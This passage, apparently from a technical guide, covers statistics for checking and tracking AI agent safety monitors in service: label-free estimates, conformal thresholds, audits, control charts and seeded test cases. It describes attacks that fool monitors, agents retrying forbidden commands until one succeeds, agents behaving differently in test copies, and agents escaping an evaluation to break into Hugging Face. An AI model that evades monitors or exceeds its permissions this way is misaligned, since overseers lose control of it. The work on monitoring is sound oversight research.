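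The size of these improvements is hard to interpret because all the calibration cases were harmless and all the shifted cases were harmful. The labels changed along with the inputs, which violates the assumption behind the method. The collapse doesn't depend on the labels, since the regression never uses them.

Leong also ran a control with no shift by randomly splitting one classifier's harmless prompts into two groups. The regression distinguished the groups with 94% accuracy on its training cases, but its AUC on new cases was 0.53, close to chance. An operator can therefore test the regression on sessions it has not seen. An AUC near 0.5 means the regression has found no real difference between old and new traffic, so any variation in the weights is noise. An AUC near 1 means the two barely overlap, which leaves few relevant old cases to reweight.

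### Why unlabelled traffic cannot settle the question

Agents might write to a customer's shared database in 100 sessions that the monitor does not flag. The transcripts, activations and monitor scores could be identical whether the customer had approved the writes by telephone or nobody had approved them.

If the monitor otherwise catches 95 failures and misses 5, its miss rate is 5% in the first world. In the second, the 100 unapproved writes are also failures, so it misses 105 of 200, or 52.5%. A method that uses only the sessions and their scores must give the same estimate in both worlds, so it will be wrong by at least 23 percentage points in one of them. A million more unlabelled sessions wouldn't help, because those could also be identical in both worlds.

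The argument also applies without the missing telephone call, when the transcript contains everything a careful reviewer would need. Until somebody labels sessions of a new kind, the data are consistent with either verdict on them. A method can choose between the two worlds only by making an assumption, such as that new sessions have the same labels as similar earlier ones. The assumption may be reasonable, but the unlabelled data can't confirm it.

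### What label-free estimates assume

Average thresholded confidence uses a classifier's confidence to estimate its error rate on new data. On old labelled data, the operator finds a confidence level such that the share of cases below it equals the error rate. The share of new cases below that level is then the estimated error rate on the new data. If 8% of old verdicts were wrong, the level is set so that 8% of old cases fall below it, and if 12% of new cases fall below the same level, the estimated error rate is 12%. The method assumes that confidence relates to errors in the same way on new data as on old, so it fails when the classifier is confidently wrong about a new kind of case.

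Another approach is to run two models on the same unlabelled cases and count how often they disagree. When two yes-or-no verdicts differ, one must be wrong, so the models' error rates add up to at least the disagreement rate. The disagreement rate gives no upper limit on errors, because both models can make the same mistake. As in capture-recapture, estimating the total requires an assumption about how often that happens.

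Leong's experiments show that disagreement between classifiers can reveal an attack on one of them but can miss an attack on both. An attack program added text to harmful prompts until one classifier scored them as safe. A second classifier, which the attack had not targeted, flagged 37 of the 49 prompts that got past the first. When the attacker could see inside both models and tried to fool them together, both scored the prompt as safe in 11 of 20 cases, which the disagreement rate would count as agreement.

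Performance-deterioration tests ask a narrower question, whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, proceed as follows:

1. On labelled data, train a logistic regression to predict from a classifier's outputs whether each verdict is correct.
2. Apply it to the old test set and to the new unlabelled data.
3. Compare the two average estimates, starting from the assumption that accuracy has fallen by more than the margin.
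4. Report "suitable" if the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

On a land-use classification task, the test detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3%. The approach depends on the regression's estimates staying calibrated on new data. Pouget and colleagues say this is impossible to ensure without assumptions about how the data changed. It helps if the new data come from subgroups already present in the old data. Otherwise, they recommend widening the safety margin and continuing to check quality, which again requires some labels.

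An accuracy test also reveals little about rare failures. If the example service's monitor began to miss all 100 failures, its accuracy would fall by less than 0.01 percentage points, far too little for a test designed to detect a 3-point drop.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, estimate misses separately from false alarms. They train one probe on the cases that a safety classifier passes and another on the cases it blocks. Each probe uses the classifier's internal activations to estimate the probability that the verdict is wrong. The system reverses a verdict when that probability exceeds one half. In tests with three classifiers and two datasets, these reversals caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had passed.

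The average of the first probe's estimates also gives the share of passed cases that are unsafe, provided the probe is calibrated on current traffic. Sandoval and Topcu state this condition, and drift is likely to break it. Even on test data similar to the training data, the average calibration error was 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. On the example service, overestimating the share of failures among unflagged sessions by one percentage point would add about 10,000 supposed misses a month to the 5 real ones.

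The probes worked better as a warning signal. In the test, a category of harmful content that the probes had not seen in training gradually grew to 30% of traffic. The system raised an alarm in all 100 of these runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. It also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs without drift. An alarm triggered a labelled audit, and updating the probes with those labels restored performance to within a set tolerance of its earlier level in 79 of 100 cases. This took a median of 600 labels.

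All of this drift was simulated, and the example service would need to detect much smaller drift, since all its failures together make up 0.01% of sessions. A change can also have no effect on the probes' estimates. When the researchers introduced several new categories in succession, two of the later ones caused no alarm. Labels were collected only after an alarm, so the researchers could not confirm whether the undetected drift was harmless.

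### Adaptive conformal methods

Adaptive conformal methods don't try to estimate the shift. They adjust the threshold after each outcome, using a rule such as

new level = old level + *γ* × (limit − error),

where the level is the miss rate that the method currently aims for, the error is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and *γ* sets the size of each step. With a 5% limit and a *γ* of 0.01, each catch raises the level by 0.0005 and each miss lowers it by 0.0095. The two balance when there is one miss for every 19 catches, which is a miss rate of 5%.

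This balance holds however the traffic changes. If misses push the level below zero, the method flags everything until enough catches bring it back up. Opoku and Banahene prove that after *T* outcomes the average error must be within

(1 − limit + *γ*) ÷ (*T* × *γ*)

of the limit, for limits below 50%. After 1,000 outcomes at the settings above, this is 9.6 percentage points, and after 10,000 it is about one. The example service has 100 failures a month, so reaching 10,000 would take over eight years. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so a bad month can offset several good ones.

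The proof doesn't depend on how the method weights past cases, so a good long-run average isn't evidence that a weighting scheme works. Opoku and Banahene designed a scheme that favours past prompts similar to the current one. On outputs from real language models, it had no consistent advantage over using a window of recent cases.

A more serious problem for monitors is that the rule requires the true outcome each time. If reviewers label only flagged sessions, every failure they confirm is one the monitor caught. The rule would then never record a miss, so it would keep raising the threshold even as the monitor missed real failures.

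Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compares fixed and adaptive thresholds for deciding which of a language model's answers to release. Under gradual drift, simulated by using the datasets in their original order, the fixed threshold exceeded its error limit in 15 of 25 settings and the adaptive one in 1 of 25. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, both methods exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers.

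The transfers were difficult for any method. The limit allowed 10% of released answers to be wrong, but the models got between 40% and 84% of the new questions wrong. At 40%, a system that could identify wrong answers perfectly would still have to withhold a third of all answers:

(40% − 10%) ÷ (100% − 10%) ≈ 33%.

At 84%, it would have to withhold 82%. A real score identifies wrong answers less reliably, so the system has to withhold even more.

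The published update rule for the adaptive method appears to have its sign reversed, so its results need some caution. The system releases an answer when its score is above the threshold, but the rule lowers the threshold after errors, which releases more answers. If the experiments used this version, they don't show how well a correct adaptive method would perform. The sign of the rule doesn't affect the minimum share of answers to withhold.

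### Refusing to certify

Some methods give no guarantee when the evidence is inadequate. On the same 16 transfers, Kotte also tested a method that withholds answers unless it can certify their error rate, and it never exceeded the limit. On data where the limit was achievable, it still released 65% to 97% of answers. But it needs the correct outcome even for answers it withholds. Kotte proves that with feedback only on released answers, no method that ever releases anything can guarantee the limit under arbitrary shift. A monitor whose reviewers see only flagged sessions similarly lacks feedback on the rest.

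Liu and colleagues' procedure did not certify a system when they calibrated it on SQuAD (reading-comprehension questions) and applied it to NewsQA (questions about news articles). Their later analysis suggested that the system could not have answered the required share of questions within the error limit, so this result was probably correct. Methods without a joint guarantee did much worse in the simulations. One that treated its estimates as exact had statistically significant violations in 662 of the 1,024 simulated settings.

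Pouget and colleagues' "inconclusive" result can come from a large drop in accuracy or from a small sample, so a refusal doesn't mean that the monitor is bad. The operator needs to decide beforehand what happens after a refusal. On the example service, agents in the affected slice could lose permission to change data until reviewers have labelled enough new sessions.

### Fresh labels

An operator can estimate a monitor's performance on new traffic directly by labeling a random sample of that traffic. This doesn't require any assumptions about how the new traffic differs from the old.

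*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) applies this to electricity grids. Grid operators need to know whether the failure of any single line would overload another. A full calculation for every possible failure is slow, so they use a quick linear estimate to decide which calculations to skip. The estimate can become unreliable under unusual operating conditions.

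Manoharan's method starts afresh for each set of operating conditions:

1. Score every possible line failure with the quick estimate.
2. Choose a random audit sample and run the full calculation on it.
3. Use the audit results to choose a threshold by fixed-sequence testing, with a limit on the share of skipped failures that would cause an overload.
4. Run the full calculation on everything that scores above the chosen threshold.

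With a 15% limit and 90% confidence, the audit must include at least 15 of the line failures it would skip, even if none of them causes an overload. If the audit is too small, the method skips nothing. On a test grid with 1,354 connection points, the results after conditions changed were:

| Method | Skipped failures that would cause an overload | Full calculations run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quick estimate alone | 33.5% | 1% |
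| Threshold from old data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Highest-scoring failures only | 6.8% | 47% |
| Fresh audit | 1.1% | 47% |

Checking only the highest-scoring failures also stayed within the limit here, but only because Manoharan allowed it as many calculations as the audited method had needed. Without an audit, a grid operator wouldn't know how many to run. An adaptive threshold could not get the overload rate below about 50% on this grid, because under stress the quick estimate predicted no overload for most of the failures that would cause one.

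The audited method needs more full calculations as the estimate gets worse. In a test on a smaller grid, a new control policy raised the share of line failures that would cause an overload from 30% to 61%. The threshold from old data then slightly exceeded the limit, at 16.6%. The audited method stayed at 4.3% but had to run 84% of the full calculations.

Grid operators can test their limit more easily than the example service can, because a computer can label a line failure in milliseconds and a small sample is enough to test a 15% limit. Reviewers would have to read about 390,000 randomly chosen sessions a month to test the service's limit on misses. Fresh labels are much more practical where errors are common. For example, Chen and Li used a few hundred labelled problems to adapt their answer filter to a new set of mathematics problems. The adapted filter kept wrong submissions to 5.8%,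 below the limit of 6.5%, compared with 30.3% without a filter.

For rare failures, the operator can reduce the work by labelling only what has changed. Suppose the example service adds a tool that will account for 10% of failures, and the other 90% stay as they were. The monitor caught all 124 positives in its old test. If it also catches 14 fresh positives involving the new tool, the upper bounds, each at 97.5% confidence, are 2.9% for the old failures and 23.2% for the new ones. Together they give

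0.9 × 2.9% + 0.1 × 23.2% ≈ 5.0%,

which is just within the limit at 95% confidence. Without the fresh positives, the operator would have to allow for the monitor missing every failure with the new tool, and the bound would be over 12%. The calculation still depends on the 10% share and on the old failures being unchanged, so the operator has to keep checking both in service.

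## Tracking a monitor in service with control charts

A monitor can pass its acceptance test and start missing more failures a month later, so the operator has to keep measuring it in service. The measurements vary from day to day even when nothing has changed. The example service's monitor flags about 36 sessions a day on average, but 30 on one day and 43 on the next would be normal. The operator needs a way to tell such variation from a real change.

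A control chart plots a statistic over time, with limits that signal when the statistic has probably changed. Factories have used these charts for a century. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) traces statistical process control to charts that Walter Shewhart introduced at AT&T in 1924.

### Baseline, limits and signals

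An operator sets up and uses a control chart as follows:

1. Collect a baseline while the process is known to be working.
2. Calculate its average and its ordinary variation.
3. Set limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the average.
4. Plot each new measurement. A point outside the limits is a signal.
5. When there is a signal, look for its cause and correct it.

Shewhart distinguished common causes of variation, which are always present, from special causes, which somebody can find and remove. For a monitor, the varying number of ambiguous sessions is a common cause, and a new version of the agents' model is a special cause. An operator that retuned the monitor after every bad day would be reacting to common causes and would probably make the monitor less stable.

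Chang and Ghafariasl give 100 to 125 observations as the usual minimum for a baseline, or three to four months of daily measurements. An operator that can't wait can use a self-starting chart, which updates its estimates of the average and the variation as data arrive. However, if the monitor was already failing on the first day, the chart will use that failing performance as its baseline.

The proportion chart, or p-chart, is for measurements that are shares, such as the share of test cases missed. If the average share is *p* and a day's sample has *n* cases, the limits are

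*p* ± 3 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

ELFT's *P Chart Formulas* (2017), a guide from a British health-care trust, shows a chart of 20 daily samples in which 1,268 of 1,893 items were defective, so the centre line is at 67.0%. The upper limit varies between 80% and 83% and the lower limit between 51% and 54%, because smaller samples need wider limits.

The average run length is the mean number of observations before a chart signals. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. With three-sigma limits and normally distributed data, a stable process produces a false signal about once in 370 points. If the process mean moves by one standard deviation, the chart takes 44 points on average to signal, and if it moves by three, it takes 2. A false signal can come much earlier than the average, so a chart with one point a day has about an 8% chance of one in its first month.

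Operators can add rules to catch changes sooner, such as one that signals after eight points in a row on the same side of the centre line. But a stable process produces such a run about once in 255 points, so adding the rule more than doubles the number of false signals.

### EWMA and CUSUM charts

Shewhart's charts judge each point separately, so they are slow to notice small changes that last. Two later designs combine evidence from many points.

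An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent measurements the most weight:

new average = *λ* × new value + (1 − *λ*) × old average.

With a *λ* of 1, this is an ordinary Shewhart chart. A smaller *λ* gives the chart a longer memory. If single values have a standard deviation of *σ*, the limits eventually settle at

centre ± *L* × *σ* × √(*λ* ÷ (2 − *λ*)),

where *L* is often 3.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up how far the values lie above the centre, less an allowance *k* for each point:

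new sum = max(0, old sum + value − centre − *k*).

A CUSUM chart signals when the sum exceeds a limit *h*. Ordinary values pull the sum back toward zero, while a lasting rise gradually pushes it up. A second sum can detect falls. The operator usually sets *k* to half the change they want to detect, then chooses *h* to give an acceptable average run length when there is no change. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a software manual, recommends CUSUM charts particularly for changes of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations.

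Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* applies an EWMA chart and a CUSUM chart to the same 16 values, measured in standard deviations from the target. The largest value is 2.6, so a Shewhart chart with the usual limit of 3 would not have signalled. The last four values are all above the target, at 2.6, 0.7, 1.1 and 2.0. Both charts signal on the sixteenth value, when the EWMA reaches 1.17 against a limit of 1.13 and the CUSUM reaches 5.1 against a limit of 5.

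### The flag rate hardly shows a rise in misses

The flag rate is the easiest to chart because it needs no labels. At its limits, the example service's monitor flags 1,095 sessions a month, or about 36 a day. If flags are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 6.

Suppose that the miss rate jumps from 5% to 50%. The monitor now catches 50 failures a month instead of 95, so flags fall by 45 a month, or 1.5 a day. This is only a quarter of a standard deviation. The software company JMP gives average run lengths for a Shewhart chart and for a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, in standard deviations:

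| Change in the average | Shewhart chart | CUSUM chart |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |

With one point a day, the Shewhart chart would take 281 days on average to signal, not much less than if nothing had changed. By then, the monitor would have missed about 470 failures. The CUSUM would take 139 days, and the monitor would have missed about 230 failures. Even if the monitor stopped catching failures altogether, flags would fall by just 3.2 a day, or half a standard deviation, and the Shewhart chart would take five months to signal.

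A CUSUM tuned to this small change could signal in about two months with a similar rate of false signals. But a 4.5% fall in false alarms would also remove 45 flags a month. A chart that sensitive would react constantly to small changes in how customers use the service, and the operator couldn't tell from the flag count which change had occurred.

The flag rate is much better at revealing a surge in false alarms or failures. If the false-alarm rate doubled, the monitor would flag 33 more sessions a day, an increase of over five standard deviations, and the chart would almost certainly signal the next day. It would also signal within a day or so if the agents began to fail ten times as often.

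### Seeded test cases

A seeded test case is a known positive that the operator feeds to the monitor in service to see whether the monitor flags it. Seeded cases measure misses directly, whereas the thousand false alarms in the flag count obscure them.

Suppose the example service's operator adds 20 seeded cases a day and the monitor normally misses 5% of them. The p-chart's upper limit is 19.6%, so the chart signals when the monitor misses four or more in a day. At a 5% miss rate, the chance of this is 1.6% a day, which produces a false signal about every 63 days. False signals are far more frequent than once in 370 days because counts this small don't follow a normal distribution. If the miss rate rises to 20%, the chance of a signal rises to 59% a day, and the chart takes about two days on average to signal.

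The operator could reduce the false signals by waiting for five misses, or by using a CUSUM. One simple version adds each day's misses minus 2, never goes below zero, and signals when the sum reaches 4. Daily counts of 3, 4 and 3 misses would take it to 1, 3 and 4. The average number of days before each rule signals is:

| Rule | 5% missed (false signal) | 10% missed | 20% missed | 50% missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
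| Four misses in a day | 63 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Five misses in a day | 389 | 23 | 2.7 | 1 |
| CUSUM | 785 | 15 | 2.5 | 1 |

The CUSUM gives half as many false signals as the five-miss rule and detects smaller changes sooner. The four-miss rule detects changes the fastest but leads to about six needless investigations a year.

These figures assume that each day's cases are new. If the operator replays the same 20 cases every day, a monitor that always gives the same verdict on the same input will miss the same ones until someone changes the system. Replaying cases helps detect a faulty update, because a verdict changes only if the system has changed, but it doesn't measure how the monitor performs on new traffic. New cases are harder to supply, since the example service would need 600 a month, six times its number of real failures, and most would have to be manufactured.

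Each seeded case should also follow the same path as a live session. If the operator sends them straight to the monitor, the chart will look normal even when a logging fault keeps half of the live sessions from reaching the monitor. The flagged seeded cases would add about 19 flags a day to the reviewers' 36, so the operator should remove most of them before review.

Seeded cases, like any set of test positives, only measure how well the monitor detects failures similar to them. If none of them involves a new tool, the charted miss rate will stay at 5% even if the monitor misses every failure with that tool.

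### What other charts can reveal

No single chart covers every way a monitor can get worse:

| What the operator charts | Change it can reveal | Change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as length or language | New kinds of session, before anyone has labelled them | New failures in sessions that look familiar |
| Scores | A different pattern of verdicts, for example after a model update | Attacks that score like harmless sessions |
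| Flag rate | A surge in false alarms or common failures | More misses among rare failures |
| Reviewed flags | A fall in precision or in confirmed failures | Whether agents fail less or the monitor misses more |
| Audit samples | Misses of any kind that reviewers can recognise | All but very large increases, when failures are rare |
| Seeded cases | Lower recall on known kinds of failure | Failures unlike the seeded ones |
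| Agreement between monitors | Failures that get past only one monitor | Failures that get past both |

Reviewed flags are clearly better to chart than raw flags. The example service's reviewers normally confirm about 3.2 failures a day, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If the miss rate rose to 50%, they would confirm 1.7 a day, a drop of more than 0.8 standard deviations. By JMP's figures, a CUSUM chart would signal this in roughly two weeks. The operator would still have to find out whether the count fell because the agents had improved. That explanation is more plausible if the monitor still catches seeded cases at the usual rate.

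Audits are slow but can reveal failures that nobody thought to seed. If reviewers read 10,000 random unflagged sessions a month, they will find a miss about once every 20 months when the miss rate is 5%, and once every two months when it is 50%. A chart that signals at the first miss would therefore take two months on average to detect a rise to 50%, and the audits would require almost 1,700 hours of review a month.

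The operator should also chart the share of sessions that received a valid score. Leong asked reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they answer, to act as monitors under tight limits on output length. With a limit of 16 tokens, three models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts because they used up the limit before answering. Software that turns an empty reply into a default score would hide this failure. For one model, the limit needed to get valid replies half the time was about 2.5 times as high for harmful prompts with attack text as for simple harmless prompts, so the failure could affect attacks first.

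### Leong's drift experiment

Leong's main experiment, from June 2026, tested a chart of monitor scores in 800 runs, using four classifiers of harmful text, five kinds of shift, 20 random seeds and two window sizes. Each run streamed 500 harmless prompts to a classifier and then 300 shifted prompts, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks.

The chart plotted the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set from the start of the run. It is the largest difference between the two sets in the share of scores at or below any given value. Leong set the limit using 50 streams without a shift.

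In 86.8% of runs, the chart signalled after the shift and did not signal on a matching stream without a shift. The other 13.2% of runs failed because the chart signalled too early or also signalled on the unshifted stream. The chart signalled on every shifted stream. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

The delay depended heavily on the combination of classifier and shift. A chart of one small classifier's scores detected a switch to Singlish (a mix of English and other languages used in Singapore) after 32 prompts on average, while a chart of Llama Guard's scores took 94. When the prompts contained machine-generated attack text, Llama Guard's chart was faster, taking 28 prompts while the small classifier's took 37. An operator therefore can't rely on a test of one monitor to predict how quickly a chart of another monitor's scores will detect a shift.

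These results show that the chart detects changes in scores, which can happen without a loss of accuracy. The stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a perfect classifier would have produced very different scores. In one kind of shift, the software truncated long texts, leaving only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples, yet the chart still signalled.

A control chart can also miss a successful attack. Leong streamed 22 attack prompts that one classifier had wrongly scored as safe. Their scores looked like those of ordinary harmless prompts, and the chart failed to detect the change in 38 of 40 runs. The same prompts raised Llama Guard's average score from 0.05 to about 0.78, and the chart of its scores signalled in 14 of 40 runs. All the runs reused the same few prompts, so these counts aren't reliable detection rates, but they illustrate how an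 attack that succeeds against a monitor can go undetected on that monitor's own chart.

Smaller changes were also harder to detect. In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, the KS chart detected the change at least 80% of the time only once 20% of prompts were harmful. CUSUM and EWMA charts reached that detection rate at 4%, which is still 400 times the failure rate in the example service, but with a delay of over 900 prompts.

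False alarms were a problem on realistic traffic. Leong calibrated the limit on one source of harmless prompts, then mixed in harmless prompts from other sources, including general chat, code and creative writing. The KS chart's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and recalibrating on the mixture reduced it to 2.6%. In two runs with a CUSUM, false alarms rose to 100% in one and barely changed in the other. Leong tested only one classifier this way, but the result is a good reason to set limits on a service's own traffic.

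### Why repeated tests raise false signals

Testing a good monitor repeatedly in service raises the chance of a false signal, just as repeated looks at an acceptance test raise the chance that a bad monitor passes. An operator that tests new data every day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false signal in 30 days (1 − 0.95^30).

Charting several measurements increases the number of false signals. If the example service had seven charts for each of five slices, and each chart produced a false signal once in 370 days, the operator would see one about every 11 days. When running many monitoring tests at once, Dolin and colleagues recommend using methods that limit the share of signals that are false.

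For a single measurement, a test martingale can keep the chance of ever raising a false signal below a chosen level. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. If the claim is true, the bettor's money doesn't grow on average, so a large gain is evidence against the claim.

To test whether the miss rate on seeded cases is still at most 5%, the operator could start with 1 unit of money and multiply it by 4 after every miss and by 0.842 after every catch. As in Wald's sequential test, the factors come from comparing two miss rates, here 20% and 5%. At a true rate of 5%, the average factor is

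0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 ≈ 1.

By Ville's inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks it. If the miss rate is 20% from the start, the total reaches 20 after roughly 25 cases, or a little over a day.

A confidence sequence uses the same idea to estimate the miss rate. It contains every rate that a suitable series of bets has not yet ruled out. With 95% probability, it contains the true rate at all times, whereas an ordinary confidence interval gives that guarantee only at one time chosen in advance.

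The long guarantee makes a martingale slow to detect a change that comes late. After a month of normal results, the total above will typically have shrunk so much that it takes about 20 days of 20% misses to get back to 1. If the operator instead resets the total to 1 whenever it falls lower, its logarithm is a CUSUM. The CUSUM reacts quickly however late the change comes, but it will eventually give a false signal. An operator running a monitor for years will usually prefer an occasional false signal to a delay of weeks.

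In Leong's tests, a martingale-style chart needed no separate tuning for each classifier and raised false signals on at most 1% of unshifted streams, compared with up to 9.5% for the KS chart. But it was much worse than the KS chart at detecting partial shifts with the two larger models. When 15% of the prompts sent to Llama Guard changed, the martingale-style chart never signalled, while the KS chart did so 73% of the time. The martingale-style chart's false-alarm guarantee also requires a known baseline. In simulations of a different betting test, estimating the baseline from 500 scores raised the false-alarm rate from at most 0.8% to as much as 4.5%.

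### Tracking errors with labels

Many changes in traffic do no harm. A monitor may handle a new language as well as the old ones, and retraining it would waste effort. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore test whether errors have increased instead of whether the data have changed. Their procedure is:

1. Choose a measure of error and an increase that is small enough to tolerate.
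2. From the original labelled test, calculate an upper bound on the old error rate.
3. As new labels arrive, calculate a lower bound on the new error rate that is valid at all times.
4. Give a warning when the new lower bound exceeds the old upper bound plus the tolerated increase.

If the two bounds each have at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever giving a false warning is at most 5%. The method makes no assumption about how the traffic changes, and it allows labels to arrive late or in batches. But it requires cases to be independent and the loss from any one error to be bounded.

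If traffic keeps changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which dilutes a recent rise. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of its first 1,000 labelled positives and 20% of the next 100. The average is then only 6.4%. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every point and signalling when any of the tests does. This replaces the lifetime guarantee with a long average run length, much like a CUSUM's. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another such method to the same problem and shows that the expected delay shortens as the rise in loss grows.

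On the example service, reviewers' labels for flagged sessions can be used to run such a test on precision, but a test on misses needs seeded cases or audits. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) belongs to a line of work that supplements a few true labels with a model's predictions, but those predictions may be wrong on exactly the failures that the monitor misses.

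The absence of a warning is also weak evidence that the monitor meets its limit. The test gives a warning only when there is strong evidence that the error rate is above the limit, while acceptance requires strong evidence that it is below. A small number of labels may not provide either. The operator should therefore also plot the upper end of the confidence sequence. If that is above 5%, recent data alone don't show that the monitor meets its limit, even if the chart has never given a warning.

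### Medical monitoring studies

Control charts have already been used to monitor medical AI. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), uses them to track the images sent to a medical model. Tracking the images matters because a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays might still give a diagnosis if someone sent it a picture of a knee.

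Researchers trained a neural network to summarise each image as a list of numbers, then charted each list's distance from the average for the training images. A Shewhart chart worked well for spotting single foreign images, and a CUSUM chart for spotting small, lasting changes in their share. In a simulation with 100 chest X-rays a day, the method detected a rise in the share of foreign images from 0–1% to 3–5% within two days. Simpler measurements, such as an image's average brightness, could not separate chest X-rays from other types of image.

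The same approach could reveal when agents start to receive sessions in an unfamiliar language. A knee X-ray is always wrong for a chest model, but a monitor may work well in the new language. When the chart shows a change, the operator can label some of those sessions to find out whether the monitor has a problem.

Dolin and colleagues follow this order in their 2025 proposal for clinical AI. They first test whether the data have changed. If so, they test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, then look for the patients most affected and collect labels for them. They argue for formal tests because current checks are often manual and sporadic, and they cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for post-deployment surveillance.

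Waiting for a change in the data before checking performance saves labels, but it is risky for a monitor that faces attackers. The attack prompts that did not set off an alarm on Leong's score chart would never have triggered the performance check. An operator can use input charts to decide where to collect extra labels, but should also run seeded cases and audits on a fixed schedule.

### Slow drift and updated baselines

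Customers' habits change, so a chart with a fixed baseline may eventually signal all the time. For long deployments, Leong recommends a rolling reference window, in which recent data replace old data in the baseline. This prevents false signals from harmless drift but can hide a gradual decline.

Suppose the miss rate on the example service's seeded cases rises by one percentage point a month. With 600 cases a month and a fixed baseline of 5%, the upper three-sigma limit is about 7.7%, so the chart will probably signal by the third or fourth month. If the operator instead resets the baseline every month to the previous month's result, each new result will be about one point above the baseline, while the limit will be almost three points above it. The chart will therefore rarely signal, even though the monitor will miss 17% of cases after a year.

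Correcting for autocorrelation, the tendency of successive measurements to resemble each other, can also hide a slow rise in misses. Chang and Ghafariasl describe a common correction, which forecasts each value with an EWMA and charts the forecast errors. This prevents false signals when busy days follow busy days, but the forecast also follows a slow rise in misses, so the forecast errors stay small. Keeping only one observation in ten can reduce autocorrelation without hiding the rise, but it makes the chart ten times slower to react.

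An operator can reasonably update the baseline for inputs and scores while still judging error rates against the original limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test allows this because it can compare the error rate with a fixed maximum instead of past performance. The operator should raise that maximum only if it decides to tolerate more misses, never because the monitor has started to miss more.

### Monitors that change their own data

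A monitor that interrupts agents changes the outcomes that reviewers use to judge it. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem with a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. When the model predicts a high risk, doctors may schedule a follow-up appointment, which can prevent the return and make a correct warning look like a false alarm. The patients without appointments are mostly at low risk, so the model's low-risk predictions look more accurate than they would across all patients.

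The example service's monitor could appear to get worse in the same way. Suppose it learns to flag sessions before the agent has done anything unauthorised. If reviewers then mark half of the 95 correct flags as false because no harm occurred, precision will seem to fall from 8.7% to 4.3%, although the monitor has become more useful.

Feng and colleagues compare correcting such errors with ordinary records and with data from randomly assigned interventions. With ordinary records, the operator has to model how people decided when to intervene, and an unrecorded reason for a decision can bias the result. Random assignment avoids both problems, but in the example service the operator would have to let some flagged agents continue with a serious unauthorised action. The operator could randomise only where the action is easy to reverse. For other actions, it could let the agent finish in an isolated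 copy of the customer's system, though an agent that recognises the copy may behave differently.

Interventions can also hide misses. If the operator blocks single actions without pausing the session, an agent may try several versions of a forbidden command until one succeeds. The session will count as caught because the monitor flagged the early attempts, even though it missed the successful one. The operator should therefore record both whether the monitor flagged the session and whether it prevented the forbidden action.

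## Deciding to rely on a monitor, and when to retest

A monitor that catches 95% of failures in a test may stop far fewer of them in service. It first has to be running on the session and return a usable score. After it flags a failure, a person or program has to intervene before the agent does harm:

share of failures stopped = coverage × valid output × recall × timely response.

Suppose the example service's monitor runs on 98% of the sessions that contain failures and returns a valid score for 99% of those. It flags 95% of the failures it scores, and the operator stops 90% of the flagged ones in time. Then

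0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 83%,

so about 17 of the month's 100 failures go unstopped, not 5. Late responses account for about 9 of them, misses for 5, gaps in coverage for 2 and invalid scores for 1. Raising recall to 99% would stop 3 or 4 more failures a month, while raising timely response to 99% would stop 8 more.

The multiplication is exact if the operator measures each rate only among failures that got through the previous step. If it measures the rates separately, it must assume that the steps fail independently. This assumption makes little difference for rates measured on failures, since the unstopped share would be 18% if the four problems never affected the same session and 10% if they overlapped as much as possible.

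Measuring the rates on ordinary sessions is riskier, because failures may be concentrated where the monitor doesn't run. If the 2% of sessions it doesn't cover contained 20% of the failures, about 32% of all failures would go unstopped.

Coverage gaps and invalid scores also count toward the limit on undetected failures. With the rates above, 3 failures a month never receive a valid score, so the monitor may miss only about 2.1% of the rest. A test that allows no misses would then need 143 positives instead of 59. The operator can avoid this adjustment by sending test cases through the same path as live sessions and counting every case without a valid score as a miss.

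### Coverage and valid output

The 99.9% coverage OpenAI reported in March 2026 applied only to internal coding traffic. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company had not monitored all tool-using training runs and other workloads.

The gap mattered in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the incident began in evaluations where the company wasn't running its monitors for misaligned behaviour. Those monitors couldn't flag the incident, however well they worked on coding traffic.

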